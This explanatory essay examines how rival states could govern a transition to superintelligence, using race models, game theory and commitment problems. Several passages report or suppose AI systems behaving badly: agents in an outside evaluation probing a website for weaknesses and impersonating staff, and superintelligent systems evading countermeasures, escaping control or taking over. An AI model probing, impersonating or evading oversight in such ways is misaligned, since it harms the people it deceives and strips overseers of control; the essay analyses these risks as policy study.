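# Global governance during a transition to superintelligence: how a Western bloc, China, Russia and other states could coexist

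## The problem: superintelligence in a world of rival powers

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from physics to military planning. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown such a system. In November, the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for an employee (listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). But the models are improving quickly, and several companies hope to build superintelligence.

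Most of those companies are American, and their closest competitors are Chinese. No authority above the United States and China can set rules for both. The governance problem is how states that distrust each other, several of them nuclear-armed, could survive the arrival of superintelligence when none of them rules the rest and they disagree about what a good society is.

### What the terms mean

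The transition begins when AI can do most AI research and ends when superintelligence exists and stable rules for it are in place. It begins there because each generation of systems then helps to build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress could become too fast for people to supervise. In an early sign of this, OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all report that their own models speed up their research, according to *China is falling behind in the AI race* in The Decoder.

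A governing body is any standing arrangement through which states set, check and enforce limits on AI, whether a council of two powers or a treaty organisation with a hundred members. No such body with real force exists. Chatham House, a British think tank, judges that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on governing AI globally.

US official documents now confusingly use "Super Intelligence" to mean something much broader than superintelligence. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an executive order, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence"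 or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", but it keeps the existing statutory definition. That definition covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, including a program that recommends films. The order does not change older regulations and contracts, and it gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

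Usage has been inconsistent since. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both terms on the State Department's page for Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative, while California's governor ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that, according to the White House, Xi Jinping agreed to the new term at a September summit. In White House documents from late 2026, "Super Intelligence" means AI of every kind, including today's chatbots. Researchers reserve "superintelligence", one lower-case word, for AI that surpasses humans.

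### Why the period is dangerous

The danger that AI researchers discuss most is loss of control. Developers shape a model's behaviour by training, but they cannot yet inspect a trained model to determine which goals it has learned. Unintended goals in today's systems usually do little harm. Epoch AI reported that, during an outside safety evaluation in October 2026, AI agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated staff but reached no private data. A superintelligent system that behaved the same way could foresee countermeasures and get round them. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, quoted by Giella, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Experiments on weaker systems cannot settle whether he is right, and an experiment on a superintelligent system might leave humanity no chance to recover from a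 failure.

Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every other state, could also start a war. Chatham House describes superintelligence as a prize that would give the winner an advantage no rival could match, and so as an existential risk for whoever loses the race. A government that believes this has a motive to sabotage or attack its rival's project before it is finished, even if the advantage would have turned out to be an illusion. The belief may be wrong. The United States had better military technology than the Taliban in every domain and still left Afghanistan in 2021, because in most wars political will and cost matter as much as equipment.

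A third possibility is that someone gains control of the world and keeps it permanently. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) lists what normally limits the damage a bad government can do. Competitors overtake a stagnant state, some of its people emigrate, other states may intervene, and more flourishing societies abroad give reformers a model. None of these limits would exist under a single world ruler. Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technologies might let such a ruler block every internal challenge and last forever. Superintelligence could supply those technologies and also replace the soldiers and officials whose obedience past dictators needed.

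The problem is hard because precautions against one danger can worsen another. If a state rushes to build superintelligence so that no rival can dominate it, its engineers have less time to check that the system obeys. Slowing every state down would require inspectors with access to every large data centre, and a would-be ruler could try to seize the inspectors' power.

### How it could end

Bostrom's concept of a "singleton" helps sort the possible outcomes. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is broader than world government, because it includes a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart as well as a democratic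 world republic or a world dictatorship.

The transition could end with a single state or bloc dominating the rest. In Bostrom's account, an agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough and then uses its technology to stop others catching up. Few governments or companies openly call for dominance, though some call for a first step towards it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they close the gaps in export controls and stop Chinese labs from copying their models. Such a lead is far short of a singleton, but it might grow into one during a period of rapid self-improvement. If the leading power loses control of its own system, the system itself becomes the singleton. LessWrong's *Singleton* (2020) points out that a singleton need not support a civilisation and may destroy it on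 coming to power.

States could instead pool their authority in a common institution before any of them has a decisive lead. This too would be a singleton if the institution had the final say over its members. Bostrom argues that a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more fairly than a victor would, and that it could end arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. But his historical examples, the League of Nations and the United Nations, were each created after a world war. Chatham House similarly suggests that a durable system for governing AI may emerge only once a crisis has made inaction worse for states than coordination.

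Coexistence lies between dominance and pooled authority. Rival states keep their own governments, armed forces and AI industries, but accept agreed limits on what they build and some means of checking each other's compliance. No agency holds the two powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton. The line between coexistence and pooled authority is blurred, because Bostrom would also count a universal, self-enforcing moral code as a singleton if it were prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole world. A practical test is whether members could still refuse or leave. A body able to stop the United States or China from leaving would have become a singleton, even if its charter described it differently.

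Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Part of his case is a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. Recent history fits this trend less well, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now. His other argument, which is harder to answer, is that some coordination problems, including arms races, may have no solution while there are many independent powers at the top level. Coexisting states would have to solve at least the problem of arms races by agreement. But coexistence keeps the protections that a bad singleton would remove, because a society that goes wrong still has neighbours.

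Some evidence suggests that rules can spread without a single authority. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) draws on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies, including the UN, NATO, ASEAN and the African Union. These bodies differ over methods but converge on priorities such as algorithmic accountability, data protection and help for workers. Turbov concludes that describing AI as a two-player race hides most of the cooperation already under way. That seems right for ordinary uses of AI, but none of these priorities requires a great power to give up a military lead, as the transition to superintelligence would.

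### Who holds what in late 2026

Advanced AI depends on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run it. In May 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China 15%, by Epoch AI's count. China's share is smaller when measured by who owns the chips rather than where they are. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

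Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of a widely used Nvidia chip, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. A comparison of two sites reveals little about national totals. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents today and will have 8.8 million in 2027, counting smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. It also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, as ServerNews reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

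China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips, above all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

Four American partners control steps in chip-making that China cannot yet replace. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it does not ship them to China. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory, while Japanese firms supply many of the wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and coating machines. These positions could erode. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that the Chinese firm CXMT has begun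 making a recent type of high-bandwidth memory on a small scale. Processors look harder for China to replace. He cites an estimate that only 26% of the advanced chips made by SMIC, China's main foundry, work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

Russia has no AI model near the frontier and only part of the tenth of the world's compute that the United States and China do not hold. But it has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, counting retired ones, which is about as many as the United States and several times more than China. Russia is very unlikely to win a race to superintelligence, but it could destroy the winner. Anyone who expects one bloc to prevail has to explain how that bloc would neutralise Russia's arsenal, or why Russia would wait while it tried.

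Most other countries hold neither asset. Only 32 host the data centres that advanced AI needs, and more than 150 have none, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. Even the American share belongs mainly to companies. Chatham House notes that private firms make the most important decisions about AI, except in China's state-directed labs. It adds that Britain's two-year funding of £100 million for its AI safety institute was less than the major labs spend in a week.

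### How large the American lead is

Analysts usually measure America's AI lead over China as the number of months since an American model first scored as well as China's best model does now. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, puts the lag at six and a half months for late 2026.

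It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro earlier in 2026, placed it about eight months behind and reported a widening gap. The Decoder, which suspects the centre of a political agenda, points out that the independent Artificial Analysis index showed the gap holding steady. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap was shrinking. It put leading Chinese models, including V4 Pro, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Different tests probably explain much of the disagreement. The American centre used private tests, on which V4 Pro did worse than in DeepSeek's own report.

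Since then the Americans seem to have pulled ahead somewhat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article reports that the lag could reach nine months if American firms block distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% in March 2026, as The Next Web (2026) reported, but that figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the answer they prefer, and a small gap in popularity can hide a larger one on difficult work. All these estimates leave out whatever the labs have built but not released.

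Most Chinese developers publish their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An ability that appears in an American lab therefore tends to spread within a year to every government, company and criminal group with enough hardware, and no agreement can recall a model once people have copied it.

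A six-month lead may matter more during the transition than it does today. If AI made research five times faster, six months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone.

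## Why rivals race when both would gain from restraint

A government that does not know how large a lead would be decisive has a reason not to slow down. But even two governments that would both rather go slowly can each calculate that they should race, because neither controls what the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this happens.

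### One race, three games

Suppose two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. Winning alone is worth 100 to a state, and coming second is worth 20. If both make the same choice, they finish level and share the technology, which is worth 60 to each. A catastrophe, such as losing control of the system, is worth 0 to both. A state's expected payoff is the value of the outcome multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

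Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if two states both hold back, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Catastrophe is worth 0 to each state. If they avoid it, each gets 60 when both made the same choice; otherwise the state that raced gets 100 and the other gets 20. On average, mutual restraint then gives each state 57 (95% of 60), while racing by both gives each 36 (60% of 60). If only one races, it gets 80 (80% of 100) and its rival gets 16 (80% of 20). Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, since 80 beats 57 and 36 beats 16. So both race and get 36, although both could have had 57. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

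If the risk rises to 50% when one state races and 80% when both do, a state that races alone can expect only 50, so it does better to hold back if its rival does. If the rival races, though, racing still gives 12 and holding back gives 10. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt their partner. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both states prefer mutual restraint. If the risk when both race rises to 90%, racing gives only 6 when the rival also races, so holding back is better whatever the rival does.

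| Risk if one races / if both race | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 40% | 57 | 80 | 16 | 36 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% / 80% | 57 | 50 | 10 | 12 | Stag hunt |
| 50% / 90% | 57 | 50 | 10 | 6 | Restraint always pays |

The rows have the same prizes and differ only in their risks. Nobody can measure those risks before superintelligence exists, so a government has to act on its beliefs about them, and those beliefs determine which game it is playing.

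The remedy depends on the game too. In the prisoner's dilemma a promise alone is worthless, so something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than 23 points for racing. In the stag hunt each state only needs to be confident enough that the other will hold back. With the numbers in the second row, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 22% likely to do the same. That threshold would rise to 63% if coming second were worth nothing because the winner would dominate the loser completely.

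One confident state is enough to start a race. If Washington believes the risks in the first row and Beijing believes those in the second, Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing expects this and races too, because it values racing at 12 and restraint at 10, even though it thinks catastrophe is 80% likely if both race.

### How bad is catastrophe?

In the example, catastrophe is only slightly worse than coming second. A government that feared extinction might value catastrophe at minus 200. Restraint would then be the better choice in every case, even with the low risks in the first row. With those risks, restraint would score 47 against 40 for racing if the rival holds back, and minus 24 against minus 44 if the rival races.

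The 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a simple rule for when to race against a rival that holds back. If a world in which nobody builds superintelligence is valued at 0, the gain from winning is W and the loss from catastrophe is D, then racing is worse than also holding back once the chance of catastrophe is above W / (W + D). That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, an opponent of AI treaties, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%, a figure that holds only if catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good.

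Some leaders might have a personal reason to race. One reader of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* replied that a person in power may see superintelligence as a chance to live almost for ever instead of dying of old age. The author thought this more likely to sway the heads of AI companies than government officials.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, models the same choice more generally. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first country to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the second receives B. A country that develops carefully while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than a half, of coming first. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss of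 c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt when it is less than c. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 20 and a stag hunt when c is above 20.

In this model, holding back is never the best reply to a racer, because a second racer adds no danger beyond what the first already creates. The third row of the table therefore depends on the assumption that two racers are more dangerous than one. That seems likely if each pushes the other to skip tests, or if the loser's system could also escape control.

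### What rivals know about each other

Real developers also choose how much caution to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

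As one would expect, disaster becomes less likely when skill matters more than cutting corners (a higher µ) and when enmity is lower. For two teams with full enmity and a µ of 2, where each team knows only its own capability, the formulas give a 33% risk of disaster. Halving enmity lowers the risk to 19%, while having five teams instead of two raises it to 67%.

More surprisingly, the risk rises as the teams learn more about capabilities. In the same two-team case, it is zero if neither team knows even its own capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is only just behind can win by taking a little more risk, so the leader has to take more risk as well. When capabilities are secret, only a weak team finds it worth taking risks, and it wins only if its rival is weak too.

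This would be a problem for arms control, which depends on states knowing what their rivals are doing. But the model assumes that the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. It calls a race decisive when a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, and openness about capabilities adds to the danger only in highly decisive races. In less decisive ones, openness reduces the danger on balance, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less.

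The missile race of the late 1950s shows how bluffing can go wrong. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The case only loosely fits a model in which the main danger is an accident during development, because the main danger in the missile race was war.

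The atomic bomb is a closer match. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and spending rose sharply. The project went ahead with its first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown was improbable.

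If AI follows this pattern, caution will weaken as the goal gets closer. Recursive self-improvement would make the race more decisive by magnifying small leads. AI rivals also know a worrying amount about each other. Public benchmarks miss unreleased systems, but they show a gap small enough to tempt the follower to take risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races for risky technologies, a moderately hostile laggard does not use the technology until it has caught up, but a very hostile one close behind the leader cuts corners to get ahead.

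### When self-interest favours a pause

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that a disaster is never worse than a rival's complete victory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and ask when two self-interested states would choose not to race. Each state either pauses, which makes its own development safe, or races. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its system causes a catastrophe, an estimate the team bases on surveys of AI researchers. They express the harm from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

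The formulas give two thresholds for C when two equal states are in a winner-takes-all contest and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. Both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. The thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning. They fall to 0.8 and 2.2 if technological uncertainty doubles, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

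These numbers are not extreme. Anyone who thinks human extinction is ten times as bad as national victory is good would pause unconditionally at 15% risk. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

In an unequal race, the leader can have reason to pause while the laggard races. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and both states put C at 3. The leader does best by pausing, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard does best by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". If the United States is the leader and China the laggard, American caution alone would not make China cautious, even if both governments feared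 catastrophe equally.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, which would make a pause more likely. They point to expert warnings in 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November, and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence is weaker than their model, because a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

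States can revise their choices as a race goes on. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can change speed at any moment. The players are profit-seeking firms, though the two economists think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Their question comes from Amodei's September 2026 proposal for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can keep up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival American developers, soon supported the idea.

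In the model each firm develops at any speed from zero to one, while safety advances at a fixed speed, g, between the two. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the hazard, roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time during a race that starts level with safety:

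- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing does. If the rival matches every step, each extra unit of capability is worth only α − β, so a modest hazard can make joint pacing attractive. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the full α for each unit, so only a larger hazard can justify slowing alone. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, the hazard must exceed 0.5 to justify joint pacing and 1 to justify slowing alone.

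Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's new work stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment. Pacing may now fail in the middle range, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. At the same safety speed, six months of hidden racing would give a firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. If the delay is too long, the threat to race in response no longer deters cheating.

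Secrecy makes a one-off race safer under some conditions but makes continuing restraint harder. The difference depends on whether rivals can respond to each other. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety levels once, so they can use news about a rival only to adjust how much risk they take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also respond when a rival abandons restraint. This suggests that states should arrange to see each other's progress before a race becomes close, when the information can still support a bargain.

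Abraham and colleagues also study a version of their model in which countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, provided that careful development gives better returns in the meantime, because those returns then matter more than the final prize. The model keeps the chance of arrival constant. If it rose over time, as one would expect during the transition, restraint would become harder to maintain just as it became more important. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar limitation because it includes no decisive lead, and a threat to race later would have little effect on a state that had already won.

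### The Manhattan Trap

Those who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give this advantage, and that states understand the stakes and put their own survival first. They argue that if so, racing defeats its own purpose.

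Superintelligence would be decisive only if it arrived in a sudden leap and overcame a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If progress were gradual, rivals would keep up. But a rival that saw such a leap coming might go to war to prevent it, or steal the research and catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

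A sudden leap in capability would also make AI systems hardest to control. Methods that restrain one generation of systems may fail on a far stronger one, and engineers would have little time to develop new ones, especially if competition had moved staff and money away from safety work. A system that could defeat the armed forces of great powers could also defeat its owner's forces.

Even a state that won the race and kept control of its superintelligence could lose the political system it was trying to protect. The company, officials or project leader in charge of the superintelligence would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, which would make a coup far easier. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory would be unlikely to preserve American democracy.

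Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, and Katzke and Futerman infer that checks on compliance need not be close to perfect. This conclusion depends heavily on the gap between 10 and 2. If the risks in the table were 44% and 60%, the game would still be a stag hunt, but a state would have to be 93% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

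A government might accept most of this and still race because it thinks it can control what it builds. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The United States regards a Chinese victory as no better than a loss of control, so it races. An agreement could reverse that choice only if it convinced Washington that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%, or lower still if Washington also saw benefits in winning.

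This example shows where the trap argument is weakest. The racers assume that a superintelligent system could defeat every army. That implies that losing control of one would be disastrous, but it implies much less about how likely that is. Katzke and Futerman argue that sudden progress makes a loss of control more likely, but they don't take a position on the actual probability. An optimistic government could expect AI systems to solve control problems as quickly as they create them. The warning about concentrated power also does little to persuade rulers who expect to hold that power themselves.

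*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes a different objection from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants an American-led project. He argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean being left behind permanently. He may be right that governments will recognize the danger and the prize at the same time. In a stag hunt, that need not prevent an agreement, but it makes each side demand more proof that the other will hold back.

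The Manhattan Trap therefore makes a good case against racing to a government that already thinks racing is very risky. In the first example, "very risky" means a 43% chance of catastrophe when one state races, or a much lower chance if the government thinks extinction is far worse than defeat. The argument gives a government that is confident racing is safe little reason to stop, and its rival may then have to race too.

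The people now in the race could be acting as they do in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so their behaviour doesn't show which game they think they are in. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and both run companies that are building more powerful systems. They might do so whatever others did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or because they expect others not to stop, as in a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, a credible agreement could change their minds.

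### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as one player with one set of interests. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies develop AI, but in the United States the companies mostly decide for themselves. A company that wins keeps much of the profit, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside it. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took losses to society into account. A race between American companies could therefore continue even if both governments wanted to slow down, unless the US government was willing to restrain them.

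Domestic politics can favor either racing or restraint. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year cycle of American presidential elections, which rewards short-term results. A president who accepted a pause would immediately face lost growth and accusations of weakness, and could never prove that the pause had prevented a disaster. But *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reports a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. A government under such pressure might value restraint more than a simple model of national power would imply.

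The gap between first and second place may also be smaller than it is in the models. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a follower can benefit from the leader's work. If open models stay only a few months behind the best closed ones, the second country gets much of the benefit without paying for the research. Raising the second prize from 20 to 80 in their formula lowers the dividing line from 20 to 5, so a much smaller danger would make restraint stable. This would not apply if the first superintelligent system let its owner stop everyone else.

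More players generally make restraint harder. In a stag hunt that needs every participant to hold back, a state that is 90% sure each of five rivals will do so, and treats their choices as independent, can be only 59% sure that all five will. Today only the United States and China have companies near the frontier, so a two-player model may be a fair approximation of the race itself. But other states could also disrupt an agreement, including nuclear-armed Russia and any country with enough chips to host a project that had left the United States or China to escape the rules.

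## Why promises between rivals are hard to believe

Even if the United States and China both wanted to stop racing, each would have to believe that the other would keep its word after the balance of power had changed. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal would benefit both sides, but it fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it, and no court or police force can stop a great power from doing so.

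In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders go to war when war destroys things the two sides could have divided. He gives two main reasons. First, states bluff about their strength and resolve, so they misjudge each other. Second, even states that know exactly how strong their rivals are and what those rivals want may be unable to trust them to keep a bargain. More openness would help with bluffing, but it would not solve this commitment problem.

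### A deal that nobody can enforce

Suppose two states dispute stakes worth 10 today and 90 later. One is declining and would win a war with probability 0.6 today, but 0.1 once its rival has superintelligence. War would reduce each side's payoff by 10, and the winner would take all the stakes from then on.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 50, which is 60% of 100 minus the cost of 10. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most 10 today. Later the rival can demand all of the remaining 90, because fighting then would win the declining state 9 on average and cost it 10. Peace is therefore worth at most 10 to the declining state, so it attacks.

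The rival is also worse off, since it can expect only 30 from the war. If it could guarantee the declining state 40 of the later stakes, that state would get 50 without fighting and have no reason to attack, while the rival would keep the other 50. Any guarantee between 40 and 60 would leave both states at least as well off as war would. But both states know today that nothing will stop the rival from taking the 40 back once it has superintelligence.

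This can happen even if neither state is greedy or mistaken. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger rival, not because it expects an invasion. Repeated dealings may not help, because a successful attack can leave nobody to retaliate. He compares the two states to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

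*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that preventive wars, surprise attacks and fights over strategic territory can all have the same cause. Bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than a war would waste. In the example, war wastes 20, but the amount the rival could win by fighting rises from 30 today to 71 later, a shift of 41. Even if the rival later took only what it could win by force, the declining state would end up with 29 in all, well short of the 50 it could win by fighting today.

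The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If power shifted in small steps, each worth less than what a war would destroy, the declining state would grow weaker but would never have a reason to attack. This gives governments a reason to slow AI development even if they think the technology is safe.

A concession can also suddenly shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Selling a rival advanced chips during the transition could raise a similar fear if the extra compute might be enough for the rival to automate its AI research.

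History supports the argument only in part. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia could not credibly have promised to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. But the Germans also hoped that Russia would back down, so Fearon doubts that preventive motives alone caused the war.

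The example also assumes that war does little damage. If the damage to each side exceeded 50, the declining state would prefer even a bad peace, and two nuclear powers could easily suffer that much. But a government that thought its survival was at risk might value the later stakes at 900, and would then attack even if it expected 500 in damage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state builds it. Other researchers think such a war is unlikely.

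Katzke and Futerman, who see the race as a stag hunt, accept that no realistic pledge could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They rely instead on each side being able to verify the other's compliance. Fearon thinks two states could easily solve a pure stag hunt by talking. If Washington and Beijing talk and still cannot agree, the likely obstacles are a temptation to break the deal and doubt about what the other side is doing.

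### Inspections that expose too much

Inspection can remove much of that doubt, but it can also endanger the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might arm and a rival that wants to check. Inspection has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the rival would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the agreement. If, for example, deterring a violation takes a 70% chance of catching it, but any inspection with more than a 50% chance also exposes the state's defences, no level of inspection would suit both sides.

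The model implies that if inspection had no such side effect, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could look as closely as necessary. Even a state that responds slowly would lose nothing by signing, because it would have been just as slow without a deal. This last step is doubtful for AI, because a state that had closed its own projects under the agreement would have to restart them before it could respond.

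Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three rivalries, and the starkest case is Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet he kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also ran his personal security, and he lived in the palaces big enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

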